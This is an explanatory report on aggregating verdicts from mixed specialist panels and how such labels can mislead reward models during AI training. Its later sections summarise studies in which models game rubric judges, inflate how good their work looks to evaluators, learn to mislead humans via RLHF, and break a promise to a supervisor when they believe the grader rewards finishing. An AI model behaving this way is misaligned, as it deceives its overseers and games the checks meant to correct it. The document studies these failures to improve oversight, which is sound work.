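Log-odds weights make a panel overconfident when its members' errors are correlated. If two engineers who are each right 90% of the time both approve a filter, multiplying the odds gives 81 to 1. If they always make the same mistakes, the second approval adds no information, so the odds stay at 9 to 1.

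Correlated errors do even more damage to Dawid and Skene's method, because it estimates accuracy only from how often the experts agree. Suppose the hydrogeologist and the toxicologist know little about filters and both believe whatever the AI wrote. They are still right 60% of the time, but they always agree with each other. The same three equations then give them an accuracy of 100% and the engineer 58%, so the weighted vote would ignore the only person who understands filters.

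Experiments with AI judges show a milder version of this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) took the best judge from each of seven families of language models and found that together they were worth about 1.9 independent judges. On one of its four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time and a majority vote 72.0%. On the other three, Dawid and Skene's method did between 0.1 percentage points worse and 0.8 points better than a majority vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also treats the pattern of shared errors among AI judges as central to the value of their consensus. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges when combining their verdicts. Human specialists may share fewer errors than language models trained on much of the same text, but these studies don't measure that.

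Weighting raters by their scores on test questions is safer than weighting them by how often they agree with each other, because the scores compare each rater with the right answer. The results can also show which raters make the same mistakes. However, weights based on individual scores still count a shared mistake once for each rater who makes it, and the answer key may be wrong.

Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs whose members tend to make the same errors. Each bloc reaches one verdict, and the rule then weights each bloc as a single voter. On a mixed panel, the natural blocs are the professions. Three engineers would share one verdict, so inviting more of them would not give engineering more votes. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* addresses the related question of who to invite, concluding that the most accurate type of forecaster should dominate a small group, but that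 a large group does better with mostly people whose errors overlap little.

### Answers with several parts

Combining verdicts is harder when an answer has several parts. Suppose the advice to reopen the well is sound only if the pollution won't return, the remaining dose is safe and the filter works. The three specialists each grade all three parts, and each has doubts about the part in their own field.

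| | Pollution won't return | Dose is safe | Filter works | Advice is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogeologist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Toxicologist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each specialist is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other. The panel accepts every part of the advice but unanimously rejects the whole. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and give an example with the same pattern, in which workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment.

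They also prove that no rule, including majority voting, can always produce complete and consistent verdicts if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views and treats all members alike and all questions alike. A panel has to give up at least one of these requirements.

A panel using the conclusion-based procedure votes only on whether the advice is sound, and in this case rejects it. The premise-based procedure has the panel vote on each part and derive the overall verdict from the results, so the panel accepts the advice. Both procedures avoid the contradiction by treating the parts differently from the whole.

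List (2005), in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, adds a distributed version, in which only specialists in each part vote on it. The hydrogeologist decides about the groundwater, the toxicologist about the dose and the engineer about the filter. This procedure also gives up treating all members alike. Each specialist objects to the part they know best, so the procedure sensibly rejects the advice in the table. The premise-based procedure accepts the advice only because two non-specialists outvote the specialist on every part.

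The next table compares the procedures, assuming the specialists are right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% elsewhere, and that their errors are independent. Each specialist approves the whole only if they approve all three parts.

| Procedure | Approves sound advice | Approves advice with one unsound part |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the whole | 25% | 6% |
| Majority vote on each part | 50% | 13% |
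| Each part decided by its specialist | 73% | 8% |
| All three must approve the whole | 3% | 0.2% |

In both columns, leaving each part to its specialist works better than a majority vote on each part. Weighting votes by log-odds would have the same effect here, since the specialist outweighs the other two on every part. Voting on the whole does badly with sound advice because each specialist has to be right about three things, two of them outside their field. List shows that this problem can get worse as a panel grows. If everyone is equally accurate and the answer has three parts, a larger panel that votes only on the whole becomes less and less likely to approve sound advice unless each person is right about each part more than 79% of the time.

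A disadvantage of the distributed procedure is that fewer people judge each part. In a panel of 51 where everyone is right 60% of the time about each of three parts, List calculates that 17 specialists per part will outperform all 51 only if specialising raises their accuracy above about 67%. If everyone is right 75% of the time, the specialists have to reach about 88%. On the town's three-person panel, one specialist replaces a majority of three, so the equivalent figures are 65% and 84%. A specialist should usually reach these levels on a technical question, but perhaps not on whether the advice is clearly written.

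The result also depends on how the panel divides the answer into parts. List and Pettit point out that people can disagree about which statements are premises and which are conclusions. A bigger risk for the town is that the panel leaves out a claim. If the drought claim isn't on the list, the panel can approve every part under either the premise-based or the distributed procedure and still approve advice that would make people ill.

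### When every expert is overruled

Suppose the specialists instead have doubts about parts outside their own fields.

| | Pollution won't return | Dose is safe | Filter works | Advice is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogeologist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Toxicologist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The vote counts are the same as before, but now each specialist approves the part they know best. If the town lets each specialist decide their own part, it has to accept the advice, even though all three think the advice is unsound.

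Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove that this kind of conflict is hard to avoid. They define an expert right as the power to decide the group's verdict on a question. If at least two people or subgroups have such rights, and the questions are connected, no rule can always respect those rights, accept every unanimous verdict and stay consistent. The parts of the advice are connected in this sense. The pollution could return whether or not the filter works, but once the panel has said that the dose is safe and the advice is unsound, it can't accept both of the other parts. Because the theorem also applies to subgroups, giving the hydrogeologist and the engineer a joint right to decide the drought claim would not solve the problem.

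The conflict disappears if even one member adopts the specialists' verdicts on the other parts, as members of real review panels often do. That member would have to accept the advice, so the rejection would no longer be unanimous. The conflict also disappears if one member gives no opinion outside their field. A hydrogeologist who approves the groundwater part and marks the others "outside my field" has no grounds for rejecting the advice. Dietrich and List's other solution is to give experts rights only over unconnected questions, but the parts of a single piece of advice are nearly always connected.

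If neither happens, the town has to choose between the experts' rights and the unanimous verdict. Dietrich and List say that for factual questions the choice depends on how competent the members are and whether their judgments are independent. With the accuracies used above, the town should follow the experts. If each part starts with a 50% chance of being sound, the specialist's approval raises that to 90%, because the other two votes cancel out. The chance that all three parts are sound is then 73%, even though everyone rejected the advice. For the case where the specialists doubted their own parts, the same calculation gives less than 1%.

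A unanimous rejection should still be investigated, because the specialists may have had a reason that none of the listed parts covers. If all three were worried about drought, for example, following the experts' verdicts on the three parts would be a mistake. The town should ask the specialists why they rejected the advice and add anything missing to the list.

### Averaging, vetoes and separate verdicts

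The simplest way to combine raters' scores is to average them. This works well for random errors, such as when two toxicologists sometimes misread an answer. It can also work when one rater always scores two points higher than the others, as long as the same people grade every answer the town wants to compare.

Averaging is a poor way to combine verdicts from different fields. If the engineer and the hydrogeologist give the advice 9 and the toxicologist gives it 2, the average is 6.7, above a pass mark of 6. Scores of 7, 7 and 6 have the same average, but the toxicologist's 2 may mean that the water is poisonous, which excellent engineering can't make up for.

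A veto prevents this. It is most useful when one person knows something the others don't, and when approving a bad answer is much worse than rejecting a good one. List gives formulas for a panel whose members all judge the same question and must all approve. If n members are each right with probability r, the panel approves a true claim with probability rⁿ and avoids approving a false one with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Three members who are each right 90% of the time approve 73% of true claims and 0.1% of false ones. Ten such members would approve only 35% of true claims. Only a few people should therefore hold a veto, each within their own field. The distributed procedure assigns vetoes this way when every part of the advice must be sound.

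Even then, one over-strict rater can block a lot of sound advice. Suppose the toxicologist rejects 98% of unsafe doses but also half of the safe ones. The panel now approves 41% of sound advice instead of 73%. If one dose in ten is unsafe, only 18% of the toxicologist's vetoes are correct. But the toxicologist's approval is strong evidence that a dose is safe, because it is 25 times as likely for a safe dose as for an unsafe one. A weighted vote based on the full Dawid–Skene model would therefore give the toxicologist's approvals more weight than their rejections, whereas a veto rule lets any rejection block the advice, however weak the evidence it provides.

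The town could make the toxicologist's veto count only if a second toxicologist confirms it. If the second is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors, the panel approves 77% of sound advice, and the two toxicologists together still stop 88% of unsafe doses. The town can find out which specialists need this check by including answers it knows to be safe and counting how often each specialist rejects them.

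The toxicologist may be strict on purpose, to give infants a larger safety margin. Giving the toxicologist a veto would then impose one person's standard on the whole town, while averaging the verdicts would produce a compromise nobody had argued for. The town should choose the safety margin itself before grading starts. If it hasn't, it can report the verdicts separately, for example that 80% of an AI system's answers meet the legal limit and 65% meet the stricter standard.

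Keeping the verdicts separate is also best when nobody yet knows why the raters disagree, as long as the town records each rater's field and reason. If the instructions turn out to be ambiguous, the town should rewrite them and have the answer graded again.

Leaving disagreements open can prevent a decision. List and Pettit show that a panel can guarantee consistency by endorsing only statements with enough support. With three parts and an overall verdict, that means more than three-quarters of the members, or all of them on a three-person panel. They warn that groups with such strict requirements would often be unable to act. The town eventually has to decide whether to reopen its well, and training a reward model usually requires a score or a preference. But if the town keeps the separate verdicts, it can try different rules for combining them and change its mind later without paying the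 specialists to grade everything again.

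## How can a panel's labels mislead a reward model?

When the town grades advice about its well, a mistaken label affects one answer. A developer who trains an AI system on the same labels first fits a reward model to them, then uses that model to score many thousands of answers that no specialist will read. If the panel makes the same mistake regularly, the reward model can learn the mistake and reward the AI system for repeating it.

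### Fitting a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the standard way of fitting a reward model to pairwise preferences, which is to adjust the scores to minimise a loss. For each recorded preference the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the preferred answer, based on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

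Suppose the town collects 100 comparisons of the same two answers from each of its three specialists, and 200 of the 300 favour the first answer. The loss is smallest when the first answer's reward is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a two-thirds probability of being preferred. The reward model learns this gap whether all three specialists were unsure and each chose the first answer two times in three, or the hydrogeologist and the engineer always chose it and the toxicologist never did. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found this problem in practice, where standard reward models predicted similar rewards whether raters had agreed about a pair of answers or split over it.

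If the specialists give scores, the developer can fit the reward model by least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and recorded scores. For scores of 9, 9 and 2, the best single prediction is their average, 6.7.

A developer who uses a rubric may not fit a reward model, because a formula can turn the verdicts on the criteria directly into a reward. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), adding or averaging the scores is still the default. Developers may set the criteria's weights by hand or learn them from preference data.

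### Why training enlarges errors

A reward model can predict the panel's verdicts well on ordinary answers and still be a poor guide for training, because training selects for answers with unusually high scores. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the AI's answers has a serious flaw, and the reward model scores these answers above all the sound ones. Someone who reads a few dozen answers will probably never see the flaw. But a developer who generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose a flawed answer 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1,000). Reinforcement learning then makes similar answers more common, so the flaw soon stops being rare.

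*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides the reward into a true part and a spurious part. Selection favours answers with a high total reward, and some totals are high only because the spurious part is large.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect in an artificial setting, where a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. As training moved the AI system further from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which the true reward falls as the learned reward rises. It notes that later work found the same rise and fall in training methods without a separate reward model.

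*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward model's accuracy matters most among the answers it scores highest. This is a problem for a composite panel, because it gives its highest scores to answers in which no specialist can find a fault, including those whose only fault lies between two fields.

### A fatal flaw that disappears in the average

When a panel's scores are averaged, an answer with 9s from two experts and a 2 from the toxicologist scores higher than an answer with three 6s, so the reward model learns to prefer the answer that may poison people. During training, the AI improves whichever scores are easiest to raise. A point for engineering raises the average as much as a point for toxicology, and adding a paragraph about carbon filters may be much easier than correctly estimating a safe dose.

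*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this with medical rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward, and then graded its answers on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The other rows of the table show the results of changing the reward.

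| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, where every criterion in a group must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

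The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Before training, the researchers had found the incentive for this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a simple paraphrase changed it.

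Combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Adding a failure clause, which cancels a whole group of criteria if the answer does something such as delaying urgent care, helped a little more. One overall score worked about as well, so the results are better evidence against adding up criteria one at a time than for a strict all-or-nothing rule. A penalty for moving far from the untrained model, which is commonly used to limit over-optimisation, restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning. None of the rubric rewards in the table returned appropriateness to its starting level. A language model judged both measures, so clinicians might assess the differences otherwise.

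The grouped reward still adds the groups together. If each group were one specialty, excellent engineering could make up for bad toxicology, so the town would need a veto between the groups as well. Several recent systems have one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) does the same when an answer breaks any rule against a known way of cheating. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a veto that can cancel positive reward but never add any, so that the check does not become another target.

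Vetoes slow learning. The method in these medical experiments generates eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the average of the eight, so the model learns nothing when all eight get the same reward. If only one answer in ten passes all three specialists, all eight fail on 43% of questions (0.9^8). When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, about two-thirds of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards.

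The town could instead use the lowest of the three specialists' scores, which gives 2 to the flawed answer and 6 to the other. This keeps more detail than a veto but makes random errors matter more. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about one point, an answer that deserves 6 from everyone gets an average minimum of about 5.2, because any of the three scores can turn out low. An answer that deserves 9, 9 and 5.5 gets about 5.5, so the answer with the worse toxicology would usually get the higher reward. Averaging two specialists' scores in each field before taking the minimum would reduce this problem but require twice as many specialists.

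### When the reward model doesn't know who gave each label

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. On a mixed panel, the obvious example is the labeler's profession. Suppose each comparison goes to one specialist, nobody records which one, and the specialists would give four recommendations these scores.

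| Recommendation | Hydrogeologist | Engineer | Toxicologist | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen with an ordinary filter | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| Reopen with a larger filter | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Use the water only for washing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 of 9 |
| Close the well | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 of 9 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. In this example, the reward model ranks the larger filter first, then the ordinary filter, washing and closure, an order none of the three specialists would choose.

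Putting the larger filter first is sensible, given the toxicologist's score of 2 for the ordinary one. But if the town had compared only the two filters, the ordinary one would have won two comparisons out of three and received the higher reward, even though the specialists' opinions of the filters were the same. A preference doesn't record how much better one answer is, so the toxicologist's gap of four points counts no more than another specialist's gap of one. A reward model fitted to the scores by least squares would give the larger filter the higher reward in both cases, 6 to 5.3.

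Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the engineer dishonestly ranked the larger filter last, it would win only five comparisons, and the ordinary filter would rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They counted how often reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both kinds of label. But the harmlessness model was almost useless for judging helpfulness, so a developer would want both kinds of label.

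One remedy is to train a separate reward for each specialty, so that the toxicologist's labels affect only the toxicology score. This requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each field. *MedGUIDE* (2025) comes close. Six medical experts scored 500 questions on five criteria, and the researchers trained a reward model with five outputs to rate 15,500 more. But the outputs correspond to criteria rather than specialties, and each question has only one score per criterion, so the model cannot show whether experts from different fields disagreed. Separate rewards must also be combined, and averaging them would hide the toxicologist's objection again.

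When nobody recorded who gave the labels, the reward model can predict a range of possible scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on the combined data and then judged each answer by the low end of its range. The better of two versions preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model. Without low-end scoring, the same version preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, so predicting a range does not help unless the developer also penalises answers with a bad low end. In the well example, the low end for the ordinary filter would be near 2 and the larger filter would win. However, one careless or overly strict specialist can also pull down the low end of a sound answer.

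A third approach, from *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), is to train a system to predict how each individual labeller would judge a new item. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as two toxicologists and one engineer, and the system repeatedly fills the seats with suitable labellers and combines their predicted verdicts. The developer therefore sets the balance between professions, which in ordinary training depends on who provided the most labels. The method needs many labels from each person, and with only one toxicologist it could not separate toxicologists' views from that person's habits. A simulated jury would also miss the drought problem if none of the real specialists had considered it.

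### Claims that nobody on the panel could check

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI has done. These raters infer the rest from their own beliefs and prefer whichever result they expect to be better. Training then maximises how good the results look to the raters, which may differ from how good they are.

In the drought example, suppose that saying the filter can cope with a drought is worth 10 to the town if true and −20 if false, while admitting that nobody has checked is worth 3. If the specialists believe that such statements are true 80% of the time, they value the statement at 4 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) and prefer it to the admission. If only 40% are true, the statement is really worth −8, but the AI still learns from the panel's labels to make it. The specialists would prefer the admission only if they believed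 that less than about 77% of such statements were true.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a model earns more reward by making raters overestimate its work. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which a model gives up real value to stop raters underestimating its work. For example, an AI might fill its advice with pages of calculations to reassure each specialist, leaving the town's officials unable to find the instructions. Suppose one model looks best to the raters but isn't the best, and another is the best but doesn't look best to them. Lang and colleagues prove that the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the second. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the raters see.

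In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model from before the current generation to answer questions about passages several thousand words long and to argue for its answers. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, too little time to read the whole passage carefully. Training with a reward model based on human judgments raised approval by 6 percentage points but barely improved correctness. Evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

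In the same study, a programming model earned reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators tended to write simple tests themselves. Evaluators then accepted 18 percentage points more of its wrong programs. Specialists with enough time would presumably do better on questions in their own field. But a toxicologist judging the drought claim may be in much the same position as someone with three minutes to read a long passage.

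Lang and colleagues suggest designing the reward model to account for the raters' blind spots. In simulations of a software assistant that could hide its error messages, this led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. The method requires knowing what raters believe about things they cannot see, and even then the labels may not contain enough information. If the panel reacts the same way to true and false drought claims, more labels of the same kind will never distinguish them. Lang and colleagues also mention combining many cheap judgments with a few expensive ones from people who can see everything. For the well, the hydrogeologist and the engineer could check the drought claim together in a sample of answers.

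Another option is to withhold reward when specialists conflict or nobody has assessed a claim. In training that compares several answers to the same question, the developer can give an unresolved answer the average reward of the others, which neither encourages nor discourages it. Giving it zero would teach the AI to avoid any subject on which experts disagree. Leaving unresolved answers out of the reward model's training data would not withhold reward, because the reward model would still score similar answers later. The averaging method requires a way to flag unresolved answers during training, and the AI would learn least about the questions where a mixed panel is needed most.

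The closest evidence on rewarding only what experts agree on is mixed. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says that ConRub-Med, which used consensus rubrics, improved on HealthBench Hard, the benchmark's difficult subset, but became less accurate on multiple-choice questions. Leaving out contested points may not have caused that drop, since the ordinary weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also lowered accuracy on a medical exam, from 65.2% to 62.6%.

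### Rewarding a field's vocabulary

Specialists may give higher scores to answers that sound like their own field. A toxicologist might prefer answers that mention a "reference dose", and those answers may usually be better. But the reward model can learn to reward the phrase itself, and the AI can then add it to an answer whose calculation is wrong. With three specialists, the AI could earn reward by adding each field's technical terms and usual kind of table.

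*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) shows that reward models can overvalue jargon. It tested four models on altered answers to 100 questions and compared their preferences with people's. The models favored jargon and vague statements much more than people did, with miscalibration above 50% on both. They had learned from general preference data, so the study can't show what a model would learn from specialists' labels. Specialists may like technical language more than other people do, but they are also better at noticing its misuse.

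To test for this problem, the town could have someone rewrite an answer in plain words and ask the specialist to confirm that the meaning is unchanged. If the reward model scores the plain version much lower, the developer can add both versions to the training data as equally good. The rewriting takes time and someone who understands the field. For rubrics, *MetaRubric* (2026) uses an easier test, which deletes the passage a criterion depends on. It found that an answer can keep its credit after the evidence is gone, which means the judge was responding to something else.

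### When a judge accepts half of a criterion

A panel can write a criterion for the drought claim, such as "the answer gives the highest concentration expected in a drought and shows that the filter can handle it". But the language model that applies the criterion during training may accept an answer that does only one of these.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained models against one judge and had three stronger judges check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied since the previous check. With a weak training judge and medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later on. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The training judges were most often fooled by answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion, which received about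 a third of the wrong credits across all the runs. Splitting the drought criterion into two would make each half easier to judge, but the reward should then require both. Otherwise, the AI could earn half the credit by quoting a concentration.

Even the better judge did not solve the problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of medical questions, but when they compared overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, which are easier to list than all the ways it could be wrong. A specialist who writes criteria for the well should therefore include errors the answer must avoid, although nobody can anticipate all of them.

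To explain this pattern, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* emphasises what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* emphasises adding the criteria together. The second study changed how the criteria were added together but not the criteria themselves, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But this recovered only part of the loss, so missing criteria may account for some of the rest.

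### Training a model to please its grader

A model can exploit a reward without any idea who or what is grading it. Another may learn to work out what the grader will reward and aim for that. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, both can behave identically to a model that does what its developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other read that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed. The researchers tested early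 and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. The same trend appeared across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotes, though it was weak or uncertain in some. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less during training. The evidence comes from one model family, mostly on coding tasks, and the released o3 had further training.

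Højmark and colleagues studied an automatic grader, but a model could learn to please a panel in the same way. Adding better specialists would improve the model's answers on everything they check, but it would not reveal whether the model was careful about drought only when it expected a hydrogeologist to read the answer. A developer could adapt Højmark and colleagues' experiment by teaching one copy of the model that the panel checks claims about drought and another that it doesn't, then comparing their advice. This would be expensive, because each pair of beliefs requires training two more copies.

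### Labels from real panels

None of the experiments on these faults used labels from specialists who each graded their own part of an answer. Even in medicine, the people who label data for testing reward models may all come from one profession. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) used three general practitioners, who settled uncertain cases by majority vote.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTumorBoard*, come closest to training on the judgments of a real mixed panel. They collected 611 cancer cases from YouTube recordings of tumour boards with specialists in ten roles. They first trained a small model on 366 of the cases to imitate the boards' discussions and conclusions, which raised its agreement with the boards' conclusions from 1.58 to 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the board's conclusion, then raised it to 1.86.

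This shows that a model can learn something from a panel's decisions, but not whether its treatment advice became better for patients. The final score measures much the same thing as the reward, and a language model did the scoring. Li and colleagues say they have yet to establish how well its scores agree with clinicians' judgments. The reward also uses only the board's final decision. In one case, the board dropped a plan for more radiotherapy after the radiation oncologist pointed out how large a dose the patient had already received. The reward would be the same if everybody had supported that decision from the start.

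All four faults are still inferences about real multi-specialty panels. Two of them follow from arithmetic. Averaging scores of 9, 9 and 2 hides the 2 regardless of who gave the scores, and Bradley–Terry training blends preferences from different professions if nobody records the profession. How often real panels produce such labels is unknown. Whether panels reward unchecked claims depends on how sceptical specialists are about fields they don't know, which developers could measure by giving them some claims known to be false. The idea that specialists would teach a reward model their own field's vocabulary has the least evidence.

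### Auditing the highest-scoring answers

Fresh experts can look for all of these faults by checking the trained model's answers, and they should concentrate on those with the highest rewards. Suppose 100 of the AI's 10,000 answers contain a hidden flaw, and the reward model ranks 60 of those among its top 200. An audit of the top 200 would include all 60, compared with about two in an audit of 200 random answers. If three specialists spent ten minutes each on every answer, either audit would take 100 hours of their combined time.

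The auditors should not be the specialists whose labels trained the reward model, because the AI has in effect been trained to win their approval. They also need time to check claims independently, because the top-ranked answers are likely to be persuasive. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted most of the wrong answers they saw. Mixing some randomly chosen answers into the audit, without telling the auditors which are which, would show whether the top-ranked answers are better.

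One audit at the end of training may come too late. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Nothing in the training judge's scores indicated that training should stop.

Developers can also test their audits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge so they could tell when a model began to exploit them. A developer could similarly add a secret bonus for some toxicological term to a copy of the reward model, train a small model with it, and see how long the auditors take to notice.

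## Can AI assistance replace some of the specialists?

Specialists' time is expensive, and AI might reduce the need for it in three ways. An AI assistant could help the toxicologist judge the filter in addition to the dose. An AI rater could grade most of the criteria and leave the rest to people. Or the town could break the advice into pieces small enough that whoever is available can check them.

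### Helping one person judge outside their field

Bowman and colleagues proposed and first tested a design for studying scalable oversight called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more about the subject than they do but less than experts. On exam questions from many subjects, participants were right 57% of the time alone and 75% when they could talk to the model, which was right 66% of the time at best. The human figures come from only four people, who learned the right answer after each question.

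Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that participants were less likely to be right after a longer conversation with the model. They suggest that participants may have given their own answer when they knew the subject and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy works only if people know things the model doesn't, and a toxicologist may know little about filters that an AI doesn't already know.

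Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. Few people could answer these questions without special training. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

| | First study (192 people) | Second study (106 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 73% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 74% |
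| People with the AI and extra help | 73% | 73% |
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |

In the first study, participants guessed, chatted with an AI and answered again. The extra help was a pair of AI-written arguments, one for each answer. In the second study, participants read the AI's explanation and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The extra help was a list of AI-written questions to look into, though experts thought only about 40% of these were likely to be useful. The "people alone" figure for the second study comes from a separate group of ten, who researched the questions without seeing the AI's answer. Two of the ten were right about 90% and 88% of the time, and none of the 106 people in the main study did as well.

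In both studies, people with the AI did no better than if they had accepted every answer it gave. In the second, online research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people who found support for one of the AI's claims may have treated it as support for the conclusion. Participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer did the same. The models in these studies are several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this also raises the accuracy an assisted person has to beat.

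A toxicologist who accepts whatever the assistant reports about the filter adds no information, like a second engineer who always makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the assistant is right 75% of the time and the town starts from even odds. If the town counts the toxicologist's approval as an independent, equally accurate opinion, it will be 90% sure the filter is suitable when it should be only 75% sure.

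### Letting an AI rater take some of the work

The town could instead ask people to judge only what the AI finds difficult. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence's accuracy 50 times. Its most common verdict became its rating, and the share of runs that gave that verdict became its confidence. Online workers rated the same sentences, and the researchers took the majority view.

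The AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the workers rated 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were more accurate (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the workers' ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

This saves a lot of human work, because people rate only 15% of the sentences. However, the published figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, including about 125 that it had rated confidently, and nobody would have checked those 125. Even specialists who never made a mistake would have raised the combined accuracy only to 93.5%. An AI rater that always overlooks drought could approve the filter 50 times out of 50, and the drought claim would never reach a person. The town could find some of these errors by having its specialists check a random sample of the confident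 ratings.

Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences by showing them different parts of the AI rater's work. Accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked out as evidence, without its reasoning or verdict. Where the AI's verdict was right, this raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, people were less accurate than they were without help. With evidence alone and a majority vote, dividing the work between people and the AI was 91.3% accurate. A toxicologist checking the filter might therefore do better with the manufacturer's test results than with an AI's opinion of them.

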